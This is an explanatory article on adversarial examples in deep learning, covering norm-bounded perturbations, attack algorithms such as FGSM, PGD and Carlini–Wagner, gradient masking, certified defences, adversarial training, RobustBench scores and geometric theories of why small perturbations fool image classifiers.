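# Adversarial examples in deep learning: norm-bounded perturbations, imperceptibility and transfer between models

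## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The usual illustration, which opens *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a photograph of a panda that a neural network labels "panda". After an attacker adds a faint pattern to the photograph, the network labels it as another animal, though a person comparing the two pictures may see no difference. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists the same weakness in models that handle speech, text, video and computer security. The altered input often also causes errors in models that the attacker never had access to, which researchers call transfer.

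### Images, scores and gradients

A computer represents a picture as a list of numbers. A 32 × 32 colour image has 1,024 pixels, each with a brightness value for red, green and blue, so the list contains 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide these values by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1, and write x for the resulting list.

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed set. The layers of a neural network classifier first compute one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the class with the largest one becomes the label. Suppose the logits are 2.0 for panda, 1.0 for gibbon and 0.1 for bear. Softmax raises the constant e to each of these powers and divides each result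 by their total, which gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, so the label is "panda".

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the output is. A common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. For the panda above, the loss is about 0.42, and it would rise to 2.3 if the probability of "panda" fell to 0.10. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, to reduce the loss on the training data. The training algorithm works out the adjustments from the gradient, a list of how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases.

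One can also hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has one entry for each of the 3,072 brightness values, giving the slope of the loss as that value increases slightly. Anyone who can compute the gradient can tell whether to raise or lower each value to increase the loss, and most attack algorithms start from it.

### The formal definition

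Write δ for the perturbation, the list of changes that the attacker adds to x, and c(x) for the correct label of x. Then x + δ is an adversarial example for the classifier f if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  and c(x + δ) = c(x).

A perturbation δ turns an input into an adversarial example if it changes the network's answer but not the correct answer, and its size, ‖δ‖, stays within a budget ε (the norm bound).

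A computer can quickly check the first two conditions but not the third, because a program that computed c would be a perfect classifier and would make f unnecessary. As is usual, the formula in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) contains only the first two conditions, and the surrounding text adds that a human would still classify the altered input correctly. Researchers assume the third condition holds because they choose a budget so small that no change within it could plausibly turn a panda into anything else.

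A perturbation can stay within its size limit and still make an image's correct label unclear. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked a classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s in 784-pixel greyscale images. They limited the total change to 5,000 brightness levels, about enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white. One version of their attack altered a 3 so that the classifier labelled it a 7, though it only weakly resembled one. Another version, under the same limit, included a term that pulled the image towards genuine 7s. The resulting image looked like a mixture of the two digits, so labelling it a 7 is not clearly a mistake.

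One can avoid the problem in an artificial task where, unlike with photographs of pandas, a formula gives the correct label. Stevinson and colleagues built a task in which the input consists of groups of numbers, one group per class, and the correct label is defined as the class whose group has the largest sum. After each attack they recomputed the sums, and they counted the attack as a success only if the correct label had stayed the same.

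The literature is not uniform about the definition either. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) separates three versions, which differ in what they compare with the network's answer on the altered input. The "prediction change" version uses the network's own earlier answer, f(x). The "corrupted instance" version uses the correct label of the original, c(x). The "error region" version uses the correct label of the altered input, c(x + δ). Four cases show where they part:

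| Case | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panda, labelled "panda" before and "gibbon" after | counts | counts | counts |
| A panda, labelled "gibbon" before and after | does not count | counts | counts |
| A panda, labelled "gibbon" before and "panda" after | counts | does not count | does not count |
| A 3, labelled "3", altered until it really is a 7 and labelled "7" | counts | counts | does not count |

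The three definitions agree when the network classified the original image correctly and the altered image still looks the same to people. The error-region definition best fits the idea of a mistake, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that researchers usually cannot measure it because they have no labels for the perturbed inputs. They use one of the other two definitions instead and rely on the norm bound to rule out the case in the last row of the table.

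### Measuring the size of a perturbation

A norm turns a list of changes into a single size. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three that most work on adversarial examples uses:

- L∞ is the largest change to any one number.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add up the squares, take the square root.
- L0 is the count of numbers that changed at all. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, since doubling a perturbation leaves the count as it was, but everyone calls it one.)

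For an input of three numbers, the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0) has an L∞ size of 0.04, an L2 size of √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05 and an L0 size of 2. The perturbation (0, 0, 0.05) has the same L2 size, a larger L∞ size and a smaller L0 size, so which of the two is smaller depends on the norm.

On an image, an L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. An L0 budget allows changes of any size to a few pixels. An L2 budget lets the attacker change many pixels slightly or a few pixels more. L0 counts for colour images are easy to misread. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel with new red, green and blue values once, whereas counting each value separately would give three.

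An L∞ budget also limits a perturbation's L2 length. The L2 length is greatest when the attacker changes every one of the image's n numbers by the full budget ε, which gives √(n · ε²) = ε√n. A 32 × 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and a common choice of ε for such images is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. The L2 length is then at most 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74.

A perturbation can stay within an L2 budget of 1.74 and still far exceed an L∞ budget of 8/255. For example, turning one pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, which gives an L2 length of √3 ≈ 1.73. The largest L2 length that an L∞ budget allows depends on image size. On a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 numbers, an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to about 12.2, so an L2 budget is hard to interpret without knowing the image size.

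The norms used to measure perturbations are not based on human vision. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly, and they left the search for a good one to others.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Security researchers call a statement of these three things a threat model. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, insists on stating it before any test, because a system that withstands a weak attacker may still fail against a stronger one.

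An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer. A targeted attack seeks one particular wrong answer t, so that the condition f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) becomes f(x + δ) = t. Someone who wants to avoid recognition by a face-recognition camera needs the first kind, and someone who wants to pass for a particular employee needs the second. The untargeted attack is the easier one: an attacker can always run a targeted attack towards every wrong class in turn and keep the closest result. (Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for an attack on particular users or inputs and say "error-specific" for what most others call targeted, which can confuse readers of the older security papers.)

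A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker does not have them. NIST uses the term grey-box for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the network's architecture but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access to a company's model, but testers assume it anyway because it shows the worst case. Biggio and Roli doubt that even a black-box attacker knows nothing. For example, someone who attacks a classifier of animal photographs knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training images showed animals.

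A black-box attacker can send the model many inputs and learn from its answers, or can rely on transfer. To use transfer, the attacker obtains or trains a different model, the source model, computes adversarial examples on it with full white-box access, and submits them to the model under attack, the target model. ("Target" here does not refer to the wrong answer that a targeted attack aims for.) If the examples transfer, keeping a model's parameters secret protects it much less than one would expect.

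The perturbation budget limits what an attacker may change, and there are often other constraints. For example, a malicious file must still work after it is modified. Adversarial examples are inputs to a model that has already been trained. Attacks that use them are called evasion attacks, as distinct from poisoning, which tampers with the training data.

### From spam filters to deep networks

Evasion is older than deep learning. NIST traces early instances to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li, and Biggio and Roli start their history with spam in 2004. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer is penalized for every change to a message. The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from single words. In one setting, it missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in the test data when they were unaltered.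 When the spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each message, the filter missed all 481. The original sales pitch stayed in place, so the messages were still spam. A filter designed to anticipate this spammer missed 93.

Dalvi and colleagues had assumed a spammer who knows the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called this assumption unrealistic and studied attackers who have to find out how the classifier behaves.

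These early attacks worked on linear classifiers, which weigh each feature separately, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study by Šrndić and Laskov of a nonlinear detector for malicious PDF files, in which the most aggressive evasion strategy succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. Šrndić and Laskov attributed this to the nonlinearity, but Biggio and Roli think the attack was good enough for linear classifiers and too crude for nonlinear ones.

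Biggio and colleagues introduced a better attack in 2013, which followed the gradient of the classifier's score while staying within a set distance of the original file. They tested it on PDF malware detectors that used counts of about 100 keywords. The attack could only add keywords, since removing them might break the file. Five to ten additions got nearly every malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. Neural networks at first looked much more robust because their score was almost flat far from the boundary between the classes, which left the attack with little gradient to follow. Adding a term to the attack that drew the files towards harmless ones largely solved this problem.

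The same experiments include an early case of transfer. Biggio and colleagues trained a source model on only 100 files, using the target model's outputs as labels. Attacks computed on the source model succeeded only slightly less often than attacks computed with full knowledge of the target. Biggio and colleagues still assumed that the attacker knew which type of classifier to copy.

Christian Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples in the same year by a different route, and NIST credits them with the name. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep image networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes were almost invisible.

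Carlini and Wagner set out the method. Ideally one would minimise the squared L2 length of the perturbation, subject to the network giving a chosen wrong label t and every pixel staying between 0 and 1. That problem is hard to solve directly, so Szegedy and colleagues minimised a weighted sum:

c · ‖x − x′‖² + loss(x′, t)

Here x′ is the altered image, the loss is small when the network outputs t, and c is a positive weight (unrelated to the correct label above). A large weight keeps x′ close to the original but may leave the label unchanged. A small weight makes the wrong label easier to reach but allows a larger change to the image. The researchers repeated the calculation with different weights, looking for the closest image that received the wrong label.

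They then tried the altered images on other networks. Networks with a different number of layers or different activation functions (the simple nonlinear steps between layers) also made errors on them, as did networks trained on a different set of images. That last result surprised them most. If two networks share neither parameters nor training images but make errors on the same altered image, the cause is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

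Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that causes a mistake, whereas Biggio and colleagues fixed a limit on the perturbation and looked for the most confident mistake within it. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples have to be minimal. An attacker gains nothing by stopping just past the decision boundary, where a slight adjustment of the classifier would undo the attack. The definition with a budget ε fits their view, since it allows any perturbation within the budget.

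### Kinds of evidence

Research on norm-bounded perturbations uses theorems, experiments with people and benchmark studies. A theorem can cover a whole class of networks at once, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* makes this kind of claim in its title. But a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and trained networks may not satisfy them. Only experiments with people can test whether perturbations within a given norm bound leave the correct label unchanged. Benchmark studies compute adversarial examples on some models, try them on others and count the errors, which shows how often the examples transfer but not why.

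Researchers study what causes adversarial examples by training networks themselves and varying one thing at a time. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, force a network's internal representation through a layer whose width they choose. The networks in such controlled experiments are often smaller or simpler than the ones people use. Tests of deployed systems come closest to what a real attacker faces, but the testers usually cannot look inside the target, so it is hard to explain why an attack succeeded.

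## How perturbations within a norm bound are found and scored

Most of the evidence about adversarial examples comes from searching within the norm bound and counting how often the search finds a perturbation that causes an error. It helps to start with a model simple enough that one can work out the worst perturbation by hand.

### The worst perturbation for a linear score

Suppose a model computes its score for "panda" by multiplying each input number by a weight and adding up the results. If w is the list of weights, the score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, whatever the image was. The attacker's problem is to make this change as large as the budget allows. (To lower the score instead, the attacker reverses every sign.)

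An L∞ budget lets the attacker change each number by up to ε, independently of the others. The largest increase comes from adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. Each number then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the total change is ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which is ε times the L1 norm of w.

For an L2 budget, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives w·δ ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, with equality when δ points in the same direction as w. The worst perturbation is therefore εw/‖w‖₂, which changes the score by ε‖w‖₂. It changes input values more when their weights are larger in magnitude.

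Both results follow from the dual norm of w, which is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of size at most 1. The worst change is always ε times this dual norm. The dual of L∞ is L1, and L2 is its own dual. L0 is not a true norm, so it has no dual norm. An attacker who may change k numbers picks the k that can move the score most while each stays between 0 and 1.

Suppose a linear model scores a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 numbers, using weights that all have size 0.01. Under an L∞ bound of 8/255, changing one number can move the score by 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the contributions add up to about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n random signs typically has size √n, which is about 55 here, so the score typically moves by only 0.017. Both perturbations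 change every number by eight brightness levels, but the one with matched signs has about 55 times the effect, so random noise is a poor test of robustness.

With the same weights, an L2 budget of 0.5 can change the output by at most 0.5 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.28. An L0 attacker would have to move 96 input values across the full range from 0 to 1 to match the 0.96.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

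A neural network is not linear, but very close to an image x its loss nearly is. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ. The gradient takes the place of the weights, and the L∞ result above gives the perturbation directly:

δ = ε · sign(g)

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker computes one gradient, adds ε to each input value where the gradient is positive, subtracts ε where it is negative, and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) credits the method to a 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues.

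FGSM tests only one point within the budget, reached by going from x all the way to the limit in the direction that looks worst from x. Even if the network classifies that point correctly, it may make an error elsewhere within the budget, since the slope at x may not hold further away. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared one step with ten on a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, using 1,000 images and an L∞ budget of 16/255. One step caused errors on 49.2% of the images. Ten steps, each a tenth as long and each with a fresh gradient, caused errors on 99.6%.

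### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard version of this repeated attack. For an L∞ budget, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the permitted region: reset any number that has moved more than ε from its original value to the limit, and cut off values below 0 or above 1.
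4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the attack starts at the original image, where a pixel has the value 0.500, and that the budget is 8/255 and the step is 2/255. Four steps in the same direction bring the value to 0.531, which is the limit. A fifth would take it to 0.539, so the projection returns it to 0.531. If the gradient later changes sign, the value moves down again, which could not happen with FGSM. With an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it exceeds ε.

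A run can get stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere within the bound. Testers therefore restart the attack from several random points and count the image as correctly classified only if every run fails. Durgule used 20 steps of length ε/4 and three restarts. Durgule reports that Madry and colleagues, who proposed PGD as a test of robustness, found that runs from many starting points ended at similarly high losses on the networks they tried. They argued from this, without proving it, that PGD comes close to the worst perturbation that any gradient-based method can find.

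Researchers can check PGD directly on models simple enough to have a known best perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues used the Cauchy–Schwarz argument to derive the best L2 perturbation for their small linear networks, then ran PGD on the same networks. The cosine similarity between the two perturbations averaged between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with about 0 for random perturbations. This check isn't possible for deep networks because their best perturbations aren't known.

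PGD tests whether an error exists within a given budget, as far as a gradient search can determine. Later variants add momentum, an average over the gradients of earlier steps, mainly to make the perturbations transfer better between models.

### The smallest perturbation: the Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner's attack reverses the problem: it fixes the wrong label and searches for the smallest perturbation that produces it. It refines the weighted sum that Szegedy and colleagues used. In its basic L2 form, the attack minimises

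‖δ‖² + c · max(m, 0)

where m is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the wanted label. For the panda with logits of 2.0 for "panda" and 1.0 for "gibbon", m starts at 1.0 and reaches 0 when "gibbon" draws level. From then on the second term is zero, and the search only tries to shrink the perturbation. The weight c now multiplies the second term, and the attack runs a binary search for the smallest c that still produces the wanted label.

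The pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each value as ½(tanh u + 1), which always lies in that range, and search over u without constraints.

The attack gives a distance for each image. If it finds an error at L2 distance 0.3 for one photograph and 0.8 for another, the first has an adversarial example within a budget of 0.5, and the second has none that this attack could find. One run therefore gives a score for every budget, but it takes many more gradient computations than FGSM.

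### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Nobody can try every perturbation, so testers run strong attacks and measure the share of images on which all of them fail. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, this share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where the others failed.

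Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran several attacks on the same defended model in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. They used 50 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. The model still classified 29 of the images (58%) correctly under a simple PGD attack. An improved version of PGD reduced this to 27, and adding a second version with a different loss reduced it to 26.

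For models with usable gradients, a weaker attack often overstates robustness only modestly. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists scores for four defended classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. On the same 1,000 images, a stronger set of attacks gave scores 1.6 to 4.3 points lower than PGD with 100 steps. The choice of test images can change a score by a similar amount. One of the four, a large Swin-L network, scored 62.3% on those 1,000 images, while its RobustBench score is 59.56%.

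### Defences that hide the gradient

The overestimate can be far larger under gradient masking, where a defence leaves the attack without a useful gradient but does not remove the errors.

Rounding alone can make a gradient-based attack fail. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 preserves their order, so every image keeps its label and the network has exactly as many adversarial examples as before. For the panda image, the logits 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become 2,000, 1,000 and 100, and softmax now assigns "gibbon" a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. That is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so the computer stores a zero. The probability of "panda" becomes exactly 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss exactly 0. FGSM then leaves the image unchanged, and a tester who relied on it would wrongly report a perfect defence.

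Published defences have masked gradients less obviously, for example by adding randomness or steps that cannot be differentiated. One defence in the ranking, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The network's output then jumps as the input changes, so the gradient is a poor guide to the output a short distance away. RobustBench lists this model at 18.50% under its standard test, but adding 30 restarts of a gradient-free attack lowered the score to 7.40%. Four other published defences in the same table score below 1.5%.

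A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack on the same model is a common warning sign of gradient masking. The white-box attacker knows more and should do at least as well, so the gradients are probably misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a testing tool that checks for this discrepancy before scoring a model. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lists other causes of inflated scores besides masking: attacks with too few steps or a badly chosen step size, and tests that leave out attacks designed for the particular defence.

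### AutoAttack and attacks made to measure

Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 to make such mistakes harder. It runs four attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss is an untargeted attack that adjusts its own step size as it goes.
- Targeted Auto-PGD uses a loss built from a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the trick above no longer works.
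- Targeted FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the nearest point at which the label changes.
- Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the model's outputs, so hidden gradients do not affect it.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) quotes Croce and Hein's description of their attack, AutoAttack, as "parameter-free". The tester doesn't choose a step size or loss, so can't weaken the test with a bad choice. According to Durgule, many defended models that had seemed reliable scored much lower when Croce and Hein tested them with AutoAttack.

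A fixed test can overestimate the robustness of a defence that happens to defeat it. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied a defence that gives a ten-class model ten extra "dummy" classes, one for each real class. Training steers adversarial examples made from cats towards "dummy cat", which the finished model reports as "cat". AutoAttack searches for a perturbation that lifts any other logit above the one for "cat". The easiest to lift is "dummy cat", which still produces the correct answer. The gradients are usable, but the standard attacks follow them towards this harmless result. Yu and colleagues wrote an attack that lowers both logits at once, and the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 58.61% to 29.52%.

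An attack designed for one particular defence is called an adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues consider adaptive attacks valuable but slow and impossible to standardise, so they restrict which models may enter their ranking. A model must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. They also accept results from adaptive attacks run by others, and rank each model by the lowest score anyone has found.

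### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the norm bound changes a classifier's answer on a given image. A failed attack does not prove this, because a better attack might succeed. The share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate is a lower bound on its robust accuracy.

One method tracks ranges of values through the network. If each pixel value can vary by ε, the method computes the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could take, then does the same for each later layer. If the lowest possible logit for the correct class is still above the highest possible logit for every other class, no perturbation within the bound can succeed. The computed ranges tend to become too wide from layer to layer, so the method often fails to certify images that are safe.

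RobustBench includes a small CIFAR-10 network trained to be verifiable, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under attack. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, which leaves about 40 of the 10,000 test images undecided. Training for verifiability lowers the network's accuracy on unaltered images to only 44.73%.

Randomised smoothing (Cohen et al., 2019, cited in Croce et al.) works with large networks because it treats the network as a black box. It turns the network into a new classifier that makes many copies of the image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, runs the original network on the noisy copies, and returns the most frequent answer.

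Suppose the network answers "panda" on a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Adding a perturbation δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the L2 length of δ. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the share of "panda" answers can fall. In the worst case it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z. The share stays above one half, and the answer stays "panda", as long as

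‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified distance is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. In practice one estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network, and is naturally an L2 guarantee. On a 32 × 32 colour image, a guarantee up to an L2 distance of 0.32 covers every L∞ perturbation of up to 0.32/√3,072, or about 1.5 brightness levels out of 255, much less than the usual L∞ limit of eight.

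### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence trains the model on the attacks themselves. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here y is the correct label of x. Durgule describes this as a min-max problem, in which the attacker solves the inner maximization and the defender solves the outer minimization. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current model, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images. Each adjustment changes the model slightly, so the program has to compute new attacks for the next batch.

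PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a low training loss does not guarantee robustness. Ten PGD steps also require ten additional gradient computations for every parameter update, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this added computation as an obstacle to using the method on large models. The four ImageNet models that Reznik and colleagues tested were trained against attacks of only three steps.

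Training for longer can reduce robust accuracy on test images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), this accuracy jumped after 100 passes through the data, when the training program first reduced the size of its parameter updates, and then declined as training continued. Researchers call this decline robust overfitting.

Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. The 30 defended ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than undefended networks of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget, the average gap was 7.6 points, though many of those comparisons used a similar architecture rather than the same one.

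Robustness within a norm bound also does not imply robustness to other changes. Croce and colleagues tested four models on CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. A model with ordinary training classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three models trained against L∞ attacks classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. However, they found that adversarial training helps on average across many types of image corruption.

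### Current scores

The table lists the highest-ranked models on RobustBench. The CIFAR-10 result for L∞ comes from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026, and the others come from its page on the software archive PyPI as of May 2026. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Images | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
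| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Models with ordinary training score 0.00% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under these budgets. The top CIFAR-10 model for L∞, from Bartoldson and colleagues, was trained with 300 million synthetic images. An attacker with full access to the model can still cause an error on at least a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 scores are not directly comparable, because the ImageNet budget is half as large and the task has 100 times as many classes.

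Defences have improved substantially since the early models. The 2018 model by Madry and colleagues scores 44.04% on CIFAR-10 against L∞ perturbations, and the best ImageNet entry from 2019 scores 29.22%. Bunzel notes that the newest model in the ranking dates from 2024. The ranking also omits a much larger model for which *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports record ImageNet scores under AutoAttack.

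The ranking of the top models also depends on which attacks count. The MeanSparse model reaches 75.28% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack alone, which would put it first. RobustBench ranks it second because an attack adapted to its design lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

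## Theories of why small perturbations suffice

Attack algorithms can make an undefended classifier mislabel nearly every photograph it gets right by changing pixels by only a few brightness levels. Researchers have proposed four possible causes for why such small changes suffice: the nearly linear arithmetic of neural networks, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, the position of the decision boundary after training, and a shortage of data or parameters.

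### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed the linear explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If a linear score has n weights of average magnitude m, an L∞ perturbation of size ε can change the score by up to εmn. A larger image has more weights, so this maximum grows even when ε stays the same. In a large enough image, tiny changes to many pixels can add up to reverse the label.

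Engineers build neural networks largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this leaves whole networks too linear to resist a perturbation designed for a linear model, so the single step of FGSM should be enough to fool them. They tested this on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale digits, with an L∞ budget of 0.25, which leaves the digits legible. A linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed digits and a neural network misclassified 89.4%. A radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near certain stored points, misclassified 55.4%, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

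Later attacks are evidence against the linearity explanation. If the loss were linear within the perturbation budget, repeated steps would cause no more errors than a single step, but they caused twice as many in the ResNet-50 that Wang and colleagues tested.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected more basically that the score of the unaltered image also grows with n, so the perturbation's relative effect stays the same. They trained a linear classifier to separate 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again at 200 × 200. To cause errors on 99% of the digits, they needed an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both come to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was no easier with fifty times as many dimensions.

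Some linear problems have no adversarial examples. In one constructed for this purpose, the left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The linear classifier learned to ignore the noise. Moving an image along the classifier's gradient to the decision boundary turned the right half grey, which a person would also place midway between the classes. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to cause adversarial examples, which also depend on the weights that training finds.

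### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that contains a substantial fraction of the volume is close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and several proofs that adversarial examples exist rely on it.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres, with radius 1 or 1.3, a point in 500 dimensions lies on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. The researchers then ran PGD restricted to the sphere, so that the correct answer could not change. PGD found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

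To see how this can happen, pick any direction and call its two ends the poles. The squared coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1, so its height above or below the equator is typically about 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Nearly all of the sphere therefore lies close to the equator. Now suppose that a network errs on 1% of the sphere and that all of its errors lie in one cap around a pole, the arrangement that keeps them farthest from the other points on average. To hold 1% of the sphere, the cap has to reach down to a height of about 0.10, so a typical point is only about that far away from an error. For a network with accuracy p, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of

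Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ is the normal distribution function. To double the distance, the error rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to this limit for as long as their error rates were high enough to measure.

That theorem requires a network that makes some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved one that covers perfect classifiers too. Images made of n numbers between 0 and 1 fill an n-dimensional cube, which a classifier divides among the classes. Take a class that receives at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of its images anywhere, where images spread evenly over the cube would have density 1. A random image from this class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance ε, with probability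 at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) corrected the formula to this form in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. With U = 1 and ε = 1, it gives 99.3% in any number of dimensions. The diagonal of the cube is √n, or about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image, so a perturbation of length 1 is short by comparison and becomes relatively shorter as images get larger.

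The theorem is much weaker for L∞ budgets. At 8/255, its formula gives a negative number even for uniformly distributed images, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues have a sharper version, but it helps only with classes that occupy a very small part of the cube.

### Whether natural images fit the theorems

The formula depends heavily on U. If the images of a class covered half of the range in each of 3,072 dimensions, they would fill only 1/2³⁰⁷² of the cube. U would then be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the guarantee would apply only at L2 distances of about 26 or more, compared with the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for such images.

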